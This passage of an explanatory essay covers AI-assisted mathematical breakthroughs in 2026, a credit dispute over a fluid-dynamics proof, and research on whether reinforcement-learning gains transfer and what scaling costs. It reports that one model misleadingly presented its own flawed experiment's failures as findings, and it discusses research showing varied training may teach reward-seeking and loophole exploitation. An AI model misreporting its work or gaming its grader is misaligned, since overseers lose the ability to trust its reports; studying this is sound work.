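The strategy also came from human mathematicians. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reported that OpenAI's result relied heavily on the work of Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa in Madrid. They build a flow by adding infinitely many well-behaved layers and show that the sum blows up. However, the outside force in their construction was too rough to satisfy the Clay rules.

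The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) explains the idea in general terms in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*. He writes the equations as N(u) = f, where u is the flow and f is the outside force. The method starts with a smooth flow u₁ and adds a finer ripple u₂, chosen so that N(u₁ + u₂) is almost equal to N(u₁). The flow becomes more extreme while the force hardly changes. Repeating this with ever finer ripples can produce a flow that blows up under a force that stays smooth, if the changes to the force shrink fast enough. The new step was to control the force well enough for this to work.

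OpenAI said its model had been in training since August 28 and described it as much more capable than GPT-6 Astra. The account does not break that training down into pretraining and RL. Staff also switched the agents to a further trained version of the model during the run, so the model improved while the search was under way.

### The credit dispute

Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working on the same strategy with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic who was collaborating with him privately. They had spent most of a year trying to extend the Madrid method with the help of language models. Buckmaster says that on August 15 they obtained blowup under a smooth force for the Euler equations, and that Lean verified the proof a week later. They were rewriting it in readable form when rumours spread. They published late on September 7, hours before OpenAI's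 announcement.

Buckmaster says that almost nobody else had chosen the forced route, and that a model given only the problem statement wouldn't arrive at it within days. He had been putting drafts into Codex throughout. He says he asked OpenAI whether its model had trained on those sessions and got no answer. He says OpenAI staff first described their effort as needing very little human input, and that the size of the team and the amount of computing emerged only during a call.

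He also alleges that Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics research, wanted Alpöge removed as an author. Buckmaster says that when he said he would go public, he was asked, "Why would you ruin your career?" He added that he didn't know whether OpenAI had used his data and wasn't accusing anyone.

According to Live Science, Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory" and said that OpenAI had not used the pair's prompts or proofs to prompt its models. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the work before its release, that it offered a joint announcement, and that the pair have priority on the forced Euler result. It argues that the proofs differ significantly and points out that its own Euler result needed no outside force. OpenAI conceded that data from the pair's use of its products, with identifying details removed, might have helped improve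 its models, though it thought this unlikely.

The dispute is relevant to how far the agents went beyond their data. If the drafts had reached the model, it might have started with the information that a smooth force could work. Even if they hadn't, it had the Madrid papers, and statements C and D specify a smooth force, so the groups assigned to them had a reason to try one. Either way, the central idea was in the published literature. Outsiders can't establish whether the model got any further help because they can't inspect the training data.

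### Blowup without a force

On November 20 Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up with no outside force, a stronger result than statements C and D. With Matei Coiculescu they also published a readable proof for the unforced Euler equations. Both proofs have versions in Lean. Tao (2026) wrote in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the Navier–Stokes proof follows one of the routes that experts had expected to work. A computer first builds an approximate solution that repeats its own shape at ever smaller scales. A rigorous argument then shows that an exact solution lies nearby.

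The general approach goes back at least to 2013, when Thomas Hou and Guo Luo used simulations to find a likely blowup for the Euler equations inside a cylinder. The new part was finding a suitable approximate solution for Navier–Stokes and bounding the errors tightly enough. People contributed more here than in OpenAI's run, because specialists chose the approach, worked with the models throughout, and in the Euler case turned the output into a paper others could read. Buckmaster listed Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex among the tools used for the September results, but the training of those models is no better documented than that of OpenAI's internal model.

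### The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture

In the late 2000s, the quantum computing researchers Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed a problem about polynomials whose inputs are bits and whose value always lies between 0 and 1. The influence of a bit is the squared change in the polynomial's value when that bit flips, averaged over all inputs. In the polynomial 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃, flipping x₄ always changes the value by 0.5, so x₄ has influence 0.25, while x₃ has influence 0.01. They conjectured that if a polynomial of low degree varies at all, at least one bit must have substantial influence, however many bits there are.

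The conjecture matters because the probability that a quantum computer answers yes is a polynomial of this kind. An ordinary computer can read the most influential bit, then the most influential of those remaining, and continue until the polynomial hardly varies. It can then estimate the probability that the quantum computer would answer yes. If the conjecture is true, a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer queries than an ordinary computer.

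The startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture in autumn 2026 with its own research system, which ran copies of an Anthropic model that isn't public. According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), the system had a complete proof on the third day, and Lean accepted it. The system later improved the result twice. The proof builds on ideas of Shachar Lovett, Jiapeng Zhang, David Reimer and others. Four researchers, three of them at Stanford, had settled a special case in August. They went through the full proof and wrote that it "draws on and extends several lines of work", combined "in a rather magical way".

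The proof was therefore new in how it combined and extended existing ideas. This resembles the composition in the nested-function experiments, but at a much higher level, and it solved a problem that specialists had built research programmes around. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, thought people would very likely have found a proof given some more years. He didn't know how much the research system had added to the model, and PSI published no account of the model's training.

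### Elliptic curves

An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b. Its rank is, roughly, the number of independent starting points needed to generate all the solutions in which x and y are fractions. Mathematicians want to know whether ranks have an upper limit, so they look for curves of higher rank. Noam Elkies found a curve of rank at least 28 in 2006, and he and Zev Klagsbrun found one of rank at least 29 in 2024.

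In August 2026 Alpöge and Ava Howell announced curves of rank at least 30 and then 31, found within days of each other. Bischoff reported in *AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve* that they gave a relatively simple prompt to an internal version of Claude. Alpöge and Howell both knew the field well. Others have since found three curves of rank at least 32. The listing for one of them, *Rank ≥ 32*, gives the equation and 32 independent points, which anyone with a computer can check.

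All these records use a technique that Elkies introduced in 2006, which slices a particular surface into curves likely to have high rank. For years his surface was the only useful one, but Samuel Li, an engineer at Samsung and an amateur number theorist, has found several more since August. Li estimates that the AI-assisted searchers have searched about 10¹⁹ curves, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. Lewis Combes, who helped find one of the rank-32 curves, sees no sign that anyone has a method for producing arbitrarily high ranks.

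This case comes closest to pure run-time search, with a reliable check and an enormous number of candidates. It fits Gwern's prediction. The record rose by three within months and had stopped at 32 by mid-November.

### Proofs that people have yet to understand

The origins of results that mathematicians haven't yet fully understood are harder to trace. In early October OpenAI released 372 results at once, among them a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quoted his wife Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for much of her career. She found that the proof rests on a completely new code, built by a strange recursive construction, and called it "alien craziness". She thought a proof using a more natural code might exist.

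Of these results, this is the best candidate for an idea that wasn't in the human record. But Moshkovitz was describing her first reading, on the evening of the release, of a paper she found barely readable. An idea can look alien because it is new, or because the writing hides its connection to familiar ideas.

The proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, raises the same problem. Alpöge produced it in November with an internal model, and it existed only as an enormous Lean file. Tao reported that, on a very early analysis, it seemed to use the full power of modern work on the Langlands programme, a large body of theory linking number theory to other areas. That suggests the model combined existing ideas on a scale few people could manage, though the early analysis could have missed a new idea.

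OpenAI's work on matrix multiplication went beyond the kind of search that AlphaEvolve does. Applying AlphaEvolve's 4×4 method repeatedly to larger n×n matrices takes about n²·⁷⁹ multiplications. In October OpenAI proved that an exponent of 9/4 is achievable, and on November 24 it published a proof that nothing lower is. A search for better methods can show that an exponent is achievable, but proving that no lower one is requires ruling out every possible method. Aaronson (2026) writes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he had never expected a proof that the exponent exceeds 2 to be much easier than settling whether P equals NP, the most famous open question in computer science.

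### Dividing the credit

These results show that the whole process, including the people who steer it, can go beyond what anyone had written. This refutes the claim that systems built on a language model can only repeat their data, but it doesn't establish how much RL contributed. Pretraining gave the models the Madrid papers and the mathematics behind the other proofs. RL presumably made them better at long arguments. Run-time search then let them make millions of attempts, and Lean rejected the invalid ones. If any of these had been missing, the proofs might not have appeared, but nobody outside the companies knows which mattered most.

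The successes are also a selected sample. OpenAI set agents to work on every open Millennium problem and solved one, though it moved agents off the others partway through. Aaronson assumed that the company had also tried the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which was not in its October release. Without a count of the failures, we can't know how often such a search succeeds.

To separate the contribution of RL from that of search, researchers could fix a list of open problems in advance and run the same agent software on all of them, with the same prompts and no steering. They would test a model saved just before RL, with enough fine-tuning to operate the tools, and the same model after RL. Each would get several budgets, for example a million, 100 million and 10 billion tokens per problem. If the model without RL caught up at the larger budgets, RL would mainly have reduced the amount of search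 needed. If it solved nothing at any budget while the other kept solving problems, RL would have brought new solutions within reach. Comparing budgets for the same model would measure what search adds.

Pretraining's contribution needs a separate test, using a model whose training data end before the key papers appeared and agents that can't look them up. If a model without the Madrid papers still found the layered construction, that would be much stronger evidence of discovery than a proof that extends the construction. Mid-training complicates both tests, because the checkpoint before RL may already benefit from an earlier model's RL. DeepMind ran a small experiment of this type when it removed parts from AlphaEvolve. Only the companies could run such an experiment on the 2026 models, since they hold the saved checkpoints and the training data.

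## Whether the gains carry over to tasks with no training reward

Most valuable work can't be checked automatically, so the forecast holds only if the gains from mathematics, programming and games carry over to that work, or if RL can be applied to it directly.

### What RL needs from a task

In a post that Simon Willison's Weblog (2025) quoted that November, Karpathy argued that the best predictor of whether a neural network can learn a job is whether someone can verify the result. He said the training environment must let the model start again and make many attempts, and must reward each attempt automatically.

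In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026), Dwarkesh Patel argued that people underrate the importance of repetition. He calls a task grindable if a developer can run many attempts in parallel against a simulator that resets exactly and always responds the same way. Programming is highly grindable because a developer can give a thousand agents identical copies of a software project and ask each to add the same missing feature.

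Patel's example of a task that is verifiable but hard to grind is using a computer through its screen. It is easy to check whether an agent ordered the right item from a shop, but models had improved much more slowly at computer use than at coding. Patel thinks an important reason is that Amazon would detect and block a thousand agents practising the same checkout, though he mentions other possible causes, such as a shortage of good image and video data in pretraining. Agents can practise on copies of popular websites and applications instead, but building the copies took a lot of human labour at the time. Patel expected rapid progress once models could write accurate copies themselves. By September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* listed computer use among the areas where its new model led the field. OpenAI didn't say in the announcement whether practice on copied websites was the reason.

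Other tasks are much harder to copy. Nobody can reset a lawsuit, an election campaign or a new company, and the result may take years to arrive. If a change of tactics raised the chance of success from 10% to 11%, it would take about 15,000 attempts with each tactic to distinguish the improvement reliably from luck. A developer can run that many attempts at a coding task, but not at a lawsuit.

### The companies' bet on general skills

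According to Patel, the leading companies are betting that they won't need to simulate such tasks. They expect a model trained on millions of verifiable tasks in thousands of varied environments to learn general skills, such as making progress on an open-ended problem for weeks and recovering from mistakes. It could then apply those skills to running a business, even though it was never rewarded for that during training.

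Patel doubts that the transfer will be this strong. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), he pointed out that companies were paying many contractors to build environments that teach models to use web browsers or make financial models in Excel. A model that could soon learn such things on the job, as people do, wouldn't need this practice. One reply is that teaching a common tool once is cheaper than having every copy of the model learn it separately. Patel accepts this for browsers, but he thinks most jobs depend on skills that are specific to one workplace. He describes a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that this was a standard image-classification problem and that training a model for it would be easy. Patel answers that it makes no economic sense to build one training pipeline for the way a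 single laboratory prepares its slides, and another for the next small task.

Patel also cites a remark by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that a model trained on short contexts may perform worse when used with long ones. Patel takes this as a hint that RL on short tasks doesn't fully carry over to long ones, though he admits he may be reading too much into it. He probably is, because a network can handle very long texts badly for technical reasons that have little to do with its ability to plan. Both of his arguments are indirect, since he infers what models can do from what companies do and say.

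### Changing the rules after training

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, ran a more controlled test with an 11-billion-parameter version of Llama that can read images. After some initial SFT, they trained one copy with more SFT and another with RL, using the same amount of computing for each, and then changed part of the task.

In their card game, the model has to combine the numbers on four cards to make 24, using each card once. During training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10. In the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt stated the new rule. The other task was to follow directions through a city's streets. The model trained with compass directions, such as "northeast", and in the test had to answer with relative ones, such as "slightly left". In two further tests, the researchers changed only the images. They showed red cards to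 a model trained on black ones, and cities around the world to a model trained on New York.

| Task and what changed in the test | Before further training | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text, new values | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards as images, new values | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Cards as images, new colour | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| Navigation as text, new directions | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
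| Navigation with images, new directions | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Navigation with images, new cities | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

In all six tests, RL raised the score and SFT lowered it. The scores for new directions count correct steps, so the effect on whole routes is larger. On a route of ten steps, raising the accuracy per step from 80.8% to 91.8% raises the chance of a perfect route from 12% to 42%. SFT's score fell to 1.3%, as one would expect if the model kept answering with compass directions, which are always wrong in that test.

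RL improved card-game results with new card values by only three or four points, and each test was similar to the training task. The experiment shows that RL can teach a model to keep reading the rules instead of repeating a habit, but not that training on the card game improves navigation.

The results also depended on how the researchers trained the model. Without the initial SFT, every RL run on the text version of the card game failed, because the base model rambled and its answers couldn't earn a reward. With too much initial SFT, the model kept using the old rule even after RL. The model could also try again when a checker marked its answer wrong. With ten tries per problem, RL raised the score on the new card rule by 6.0 points, compared with only 0.5 points with one try.

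*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) attributes the gap to the training data and proposes to close it by filtering SFT examples. This is plausible because RL filters its own data, as GRPO does when it ignores problems that the model always or never solves. Sheng and colleagues' replay of saved RL rollouts also suggests that the data matter more than the loss. If so, developers could get some of this transfer from supervised training, and RL's advantage would be that it produces suitable data automatically.

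### Harder, combined and inventive mathematics

*OMEGA* measures how far the gains from RL extend in mathematics. Its problems come from 40 templates, and a program can make each template's problems harder, for example by replacing an octagon with a twelve-sided figure. The researchers used GRPO to train the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on 1,000 problems, then tested it on three kinds of new problem: harder versions of the training problems, problems that needed two skills the model had practised separately, and problems that looked familiar but needed a different method. The model mostly failed at the second kind.

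Transfer to harder problems varied by subject. The model trained with RL on the two easiest levels. On a type of logic puzzle that it had solved 30% of the time, its score rose by 61 points at those levels and by 53 points at a harder level. In geometry, its score rose by 31 points at the trained levels and by 8 points at a harder level. For finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, its score at level three rose only from 6% to 10%. The score at level five stayed at 3%, even when training covered levels one to four.

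Problems that needed a new method showed almost no improvement. In one case, the training problems asked for the roots of polynomials that have fractions as solutions, so a model can list the possible fractions and test them. The test included the equation

x⁵ + 10x³ + 20x − 4 = 0,

which has no such solution. Substituting x = t − 2/t turns it into t⁵ − 32/t⁵ = 4, which is a quadratic equation in t⁵. One of its solutions is t⁵ = 8, which gives x ≈ 0.196. Nothing in the training problems rewarded looking for a substitution like this. On problems about the rank of a matrix, the untrained model did unusually well with the new method, and RL made it worse.

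These results show a risk of narrow training, since RL made the rewarded method more common and, in the matrix case, this crowded out a better one. They are weaker evidence about the companies' bet, which depends on thousands of different environments, because the researchers trained a small model on a few kinds of problem. The 2026 proofs of open problems also show that much larger systems can combine ideas in ways that *OMEGA*'s models could not, although run-time search and people's choices contributed to those proofs.

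### Tests built from unfamiliar tasks

ARC-AGI-3 tests a model on small interactive games without instructions, so it has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%. So unfamiliar tasks are no longer a general obstacle for the best models, at least when the tasks are short and give clear feedback. Models have also improved quickly at longer games. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that, within six months, the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of attempts at its base difficulty.

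MindStudio, a software company, noted that OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra with an adapter that kept its reasoning from one move to the next, while the older models in the comparison did not have one. This difference affects how much of the improvement can be credited to the model, but not whether the system can solve the games. MindStudio called the result a step change in interactive reasoning. It also noted that the ARC Prize team, which runs the test, doesn't consider a perfect score proof of general intelligence.

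The main difficulty for the forecast is that such games are verifiable, and a developer can generate thousands of similar ones to train on. A high score then shows that the model can handle games it hasn't seen, but not that it can handle work that nobody can turn into a game. OpenAI didn't say in its announcement how much of this training GPT-6 Astra had.

Comparing scores on public and private test questions gives some idea of how much the public scores depend on preparation. GDPval is a set of work tasks from 44 occupations. Mercor, a company that supplies AI developers with training data and tests, compared scores on the public GDPval tasks with scores on its own extended version.

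| Model | Public tasks | Mercor's extended version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% |

Every score fell, by between 13 and 27 points, and Fable 5 went from last on the public tasks to first on Mercor's new ones. A likely explanation is that the other models had adapted to the public tasks, or to very similar ones, and that some of what they gained there did not carry over. Mercor's tasks may also be harder, but that alone wouldn't explain the change in ranking. Mercor has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells new tasks.

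### Work that people have to judge

In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles. Staff graded the results by hand against the standard they apply to employees. A score of 100% would mean that the group could hand the task over to the model.

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgement or picking up a style from examples. When GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models, it gave them so few tokens that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had many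 examples of Epoch's graphics but still produced a cluttered chart where a human designer made a simple one.

In November, Epoch tested six newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempt and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

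The pattern is consistent with limited transfer, since the models were weakest where an automatic reward is hardest to build. But the headline result partly reflects how Epoch chose the tasks. It dropped one, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 could already do it acceptably most of the time, so the remaining tasks are ones that models still fail. The best score also rose by 17 points in about three weeks, if the two rounds are comparable. A model can improve on ungraded work without transfer from RL, because developers can add better pretraining data or pay experts to write examples and grade attempts.

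Freelance work shows a similar trend. The Remote Labor Index measures the share of commissioned projects, such as architectural drawings, animations and web applications, on which people judge an AI system's work to be at least as good as a professional's. The best system scored 2.5% when the test came out, according to a passage quoted by Human Progress. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that three newer models, Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, scored above every earlier one. The software around the models also improved, so the higher scores can't be credited to training alone. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), Ethan Mollick, who had early access to Fable 5.2, wrote that it was often as good as an expert but still fell well behind people in parts of many tasks.

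### Seeking reward as a skill that transfers

Varied training could also teach a model habits that developers don't want. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij and colleagues, December 2026) presents a mathematical framework that predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied RL favours strategies that work in every environment. One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which the model reasons about how its work will be graded and then does whatever scores well.

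*Physics of RL*, an earlier post on the forum LessWrong, works through the idea with a toy model. Suppose a model seeks reward in a share p of its rollouts and earns an average reward of a in them. In the rest, it relies on local skills, which are habits that suit only the current environment, and earns b. Its expected reward is

R = p · a + (1 − p) · b.

If a softmax or similar function sets p, the gradient pushes towards reward-seeking with a strength of

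p(1 − p)(a − b).

As with rare correct answers, the push is tiny while p is small, and it disappears once the local skills earn as much.

An invented example shows why variety matters. Suppose p starts at 0.1%, reward-seeking earns 0.3 more than the local skills, and the learning rate is one. Then p needs about 3,300 updates to take off. Suppose also that the local skills need 100 updates in an environment to close the gap. In a single environment they close it long before p takes off, and reward-seeking never spreads. Now suppose the updates are divided among n environments, and that reward-seeking learned in one carries over to all the others while local skills don't carry over at all. The local skills then need 100 × n updates in total, so reward-seeking takes off first when there are more than about 33 environments. If p starts at 0.01%, that threshold rises to about 330.

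In this calculation, if reward-seeking is ten times rarer at the start, it takes only ten times as many environments to bring it out. *Physics of RL* found a similar relationship in simulations with up to 10,000 different environments. A laboratory that trains a model in thousands of environments to teach it general problem-solving might therefore also teach it a general habit of pleasing the grader.

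It is hard to predict what such a model would do on a task with no grader. The post suggests that it might behave very badly, or behave well by considering what a good grader would want. Either way, good results in training would be weak evidence of how it would behave on other tasks.

The toy model's conclusion depends on the assumptions that every rollout is one of two kinds and that local skills don't also help a reward-seeker. One commenter argued that if reward-seeking relies on the local skills in each environment, it has no advantage and shouldn't spread. Another pointed out that arithmetic also works in many environments, so generality alone doesn't distinguish reward-seeking. The same mathematics would favour useful habits, such as checking one's work.

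There is some evidence that the problem is real. The post cites a real training run in which reasoning about reward emerged without anyone intending it. In *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, models trained in four games with loopholes, such as a flawed measure of success, often learned to exploit them. Neither result tests the prediction about variety. Testing it would require training the same model with the same amount of compute on different numbers of environments, and measuring how often it reasons about its reward.

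*Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* suggests a possible remedy. In its simulations, the strategies a model tries first can determine which one RL strengthens, so developers might use mid-training and SFT to make reward-seeking rarer before RL begins. In the calculation above, each tenfold reduction in reward-seeking would offset only a tenfold increase in variety.

### A model whose weights stop changing

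Richard Sutton objects to training a model and then releasing it with fixed weights. He and Khurram Javed, a former student, founded Oak Lab to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. In *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, an October 2026 Sequoia Capital podcast, they defend what they call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator. On this view, an agent can only approximate the world and has to keep updating its approximation, so no amount of training before release would be enough. They also call synthetic data "a big mistake", which would rule out much of current mid-training.

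If they are right, transfer from RL has a limit that more environments can't remove. A model could learn excellent general habits and still not know how one company's departments work together, or what has changed there since last month. Sutton and Javed say that a method called continual backprop can cure catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a network to lose old skills as it learns new ones, but they haven't yet shown this at the scale of the leading language models.

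The usual reply is that a model can learn within its context window, without changing its weights. As Patel puts the opposing case, a new employee is often said to take six months to become useful, and if six months of work fitted into the context window, the model could learn the job there. Training needs far more examples than a person does, but that wouldn't matter, because the effort would be spread over billions of sessions.

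*AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* (Ou) provides some support for this. Epoch had models play a complex board game ten times in a row. Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first to improve substantially, and they improved almost as much as people did. A released model's weights don't change between games, so the models must have learned from what they could read about earlier games. Ten plays of one game are still much less experience than six months in a job.

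Memory makes it hard to extend a model's context much further. Patel calculates that Llama 3, with 70 billion parameters, stores 320 kilobytes for each token in its context. At a million tokens per working day, six months of work would take about 40 terabytes. Newer designs compress this a great deal, but Patel wants models to put the lessons they learn back into their weights. He argues that people also learn by compression, keeping a few useful lessons and forgetting the rest.

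One way to do this is on-policy self-distillation. After a long session, developers train a copy of the model that can't see the session's history to match, token by token, the predictions of a copy that can. This needs no verifiable reward, and it gives feedback on every token instead of one score for the whole attempt. In a more speculative method, which Patel calls dreaming, the model builds a simulation of its workplace and practises there. He cites EfficientZero, a program that would probably beat a human novice at a new Atari game after each had played for two hours, because it also played dozens of imagined games for every real step. Sutton and Javed's hypothesis is a direct objection to dreaming as a complete solution, because a simulation of an office would leave out most of what matters about it. It is a weaker objection to distilling real sessions.

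Developers can also retrain more often. Interconnects' *What comes next with reinforcement learning* predicts that frequent releases that feel like continual learning will become normal across the industry. A reader who replied to Patel's December essay described a stronger version, in which thousands of copies of a model identify the skills they lack, write new training environments and update the model they share. Together they might learn a job faster than a person, even if they needed a thousand times as much data.

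This reply works best for skills that many users need. Patel notes that the coding tool Cursor already updates its suggestions from more than 400 million requests a day, but it learns the same thing from all of them, namely which edits programmers accept. Nobody has shown a system that learns something different for each customer from that customer's data alone. The reader also conceded that the method would not work for some skills, such as winning a war, because no one can send a thousand copies of a model into a thousand different wars.

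## What scaling the combination costs and what it has bought

The forecast's last requirement is that scaling stays affordable. In October 2025 Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI governance at Oxford, argued that the period of cheap scaling was nearly over. He based this on how little feedback RL gives and on the slope of a few charts that OpenAI published.

### Bits of feedback

Ord compares his Oxford Martin AIGI estimate of one bit per 10,000 tokens with pretraining. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits of information, but a model learns less than that from each token because it can partly predict the token from the preceding text and from how common each token is. He estimates about three bits per token for most of pretraining. As a check, he notes that GPT-4's roughly 10¹² parameters hold about 3 × 10¹³ bits, enough for three bits from each of the roughly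 10¹³ tokens it trained on.

A pass-or-fail reward yields a full bit of information only when the model succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 1%, the average is 0.08 bits, because almost every result is a failure, as expected. Long tasks yield even less information per token. Ord guesses that o3 wrote about a million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour and a half. Training on such tasks would give less than one bit per million tokens, around three million times less per token than pretraining.

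He adds that these are upper limits, not measurements of what a model actually learns. Partial credit would raise them. He also notes, as Millidge later did, that a bit of information about success is usually more valuable than a bit of text. Ord suspects that the real drawback of RL is that its improvements are narrower. Pretraining improved models on thousands of subjects that no developer had in mind, and he expects RL to improve them mainly on the subjects developers choose.

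### Reading the o1 and o3 charts

When OpenAI announced o1, it published two charts of accuracy on AIME problems, one against the compute used for RL and one against the compute used at run time. The compute axes were logarithmic and had no numbers, but Ord judged that each covered about a hundredfold range. Over that range, more run-time compute raised accuracy from roughly 20% to 80%, and more RL raised it from about 33% to 66%. The RL line is half as steep, so going from 20% to 80% through RL alone would take about 10,000 times as much compute. Similarly, in a chart from the o3 launch, accuracy rose from about 26% to 88% as RL compute grew 10,000-fold.

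Ord compared RL with pretraining using estimates that 100 times as much training compute improves a model about as much as 1,000 times as much run-time compute. For the same improvement, the increase in RL compute has to be the square of the increase in run-time compute, so matching a hundredfold increase in pretraining would take a million times as much RL. The pretraining runs for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 were each about a hundred times larger than the one before.

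Ord's figure of a million times as much RL is sensitive to how much search the extra training replaces. In the Hex experiments that Gwern cited, ten times as much training cut the search needed by a factor of 15, so a hundred times as much would cut it by a factor of 225. At that rate, Ord's method gives about 50,000 times as much RL.

The charts are also weak evidence about how clever the run-time search is. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* points out that the middle of an S-shaped curve looks straight on a logarithmic axis, so it is hard to tell o1's reasoning from brute force using the published chart. Drawing many independent samples also produces an S-shaped curve, as the pass@k formula shows.

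RL was nonetheless cheap to scale at first, because it started from almost nothing. The table shows how the cost of each tenfold increase grows, counting only pretraining and RL.

| RL compute as a share of pretraining compute | Effect of ten times more RL on total training compute |
|---|---|
| 1% | × 1.09 |
| 10% | × 1.8 |
| 100% | × 5.5 |
| 1,000% | × 9.2 |

Ord places o1 near the first row and o3 near the second. A chart that xAI showed in July 2025 suggested that Grok 4 had reached the third. He thought the other leading companies were not far behind and could perhaps scale RL tenfold once more before further scaling stopped being cheap. He estimated that scaling RL a million times beyond Grok 4 would take five years of the world's electricity.

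### How much of the gain is longer reasoning

Ord also asked where the improvement in reasoning models comes from. He compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 with the October 2024 version of Sonnet 3.5, which he assumed was its starting point. He measured how much RL raised the score when both models wrote answers of the same length, and how much more Sonnet 3.7 gained by reasoning for up to 30 times as long.

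| Test | Points gained at equal length | Points gained from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

A company therefore pays for RL once but for longer reasoning on every question. The table is less useful for judging what RL contributes, because the base model couldn't make good use of 30 times as many tokens until RL taught it to. Ord agrees that RL made the longer reasoning possible. A fairer reading is that RL's main effect in early reasoning models was to make run-time compute worth buying.

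Redwood Research's reply, *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling*, disputes that this continued. One of its readers suggested checking whether the cost of running models on METR's tasks doubles faster than the length of the tasks they can complete.

### Is the exponent 3, or closer to 2?

A commenter found a gap between Ord's two arguments. If RL needed 10,000 times as much compute as pretraining at every level of skill, its curve on a logarithmic axis would be further to the right but just as steep. The curve would be shallower only if RL's disadvantage grew during training.

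The commenter saw two likely reasons why RL might scale worse than pretraining. Attempts get longer as tasks get harder, so each bit of information takes more tokens. The model also overfits to its particular training problems, because companies had been scaling RL compute faster than the supply of good problems. As compute becomes expensive, buying more problems becomes the better deal, which should undo some of this effect. The commenter guessed that RL is worse than pretraining by a power of 1.5 to 2, not 3.

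| Power by which RL is worse | RL increase that matches 10 times more pretraining | RL increase that matches 100 times more pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 32 times | 1,000 times |
| 2 | 100 times | 10,000 times |
| 3 | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times |

Growing attempts alone can account for a power of 2. While DeepSeek trained R1, the average response grew from 500 tokens to about 9,000 over 8,000 steps, or about one token per step. If the length of an attempt grows in proportion to nᵏ, where n is the number of updates so far, the total compute C grows as

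C ∝ nᵏ⁺¹, so log n = log C / (k + 1) + a constant.

With k = 1, a hundred times as much compute produces only ten times as many updates. If skill rises with the logarithm of the number of updates, the slope of skill against the logarithm of compute is halved. Ord worked out this case and accepted that information per token could not explain the whole slowdown he measured. It would explain all of it only if run-time compute were as effective as pretraining compute, which is inconsistent with his own exchange rate between the two.

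Another participant thought the exchange rate might not decide how companies spend. RL can teach skills that rarely appear in existing text, and good text for pretraining may run out. A company could then reasonably put most of its compute into RL, even if pretraining would improve everything else with less compute.

### A law for RL alone

Ord had to read slopes off charts without numbers. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, ran the experiments, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours, most of it on a model with 8 billion parameters and mathematics problems. They fitted the success rate R on 1,000 held-out problems after RL compute C with

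R(C) − R₀ = (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)ᴮ).

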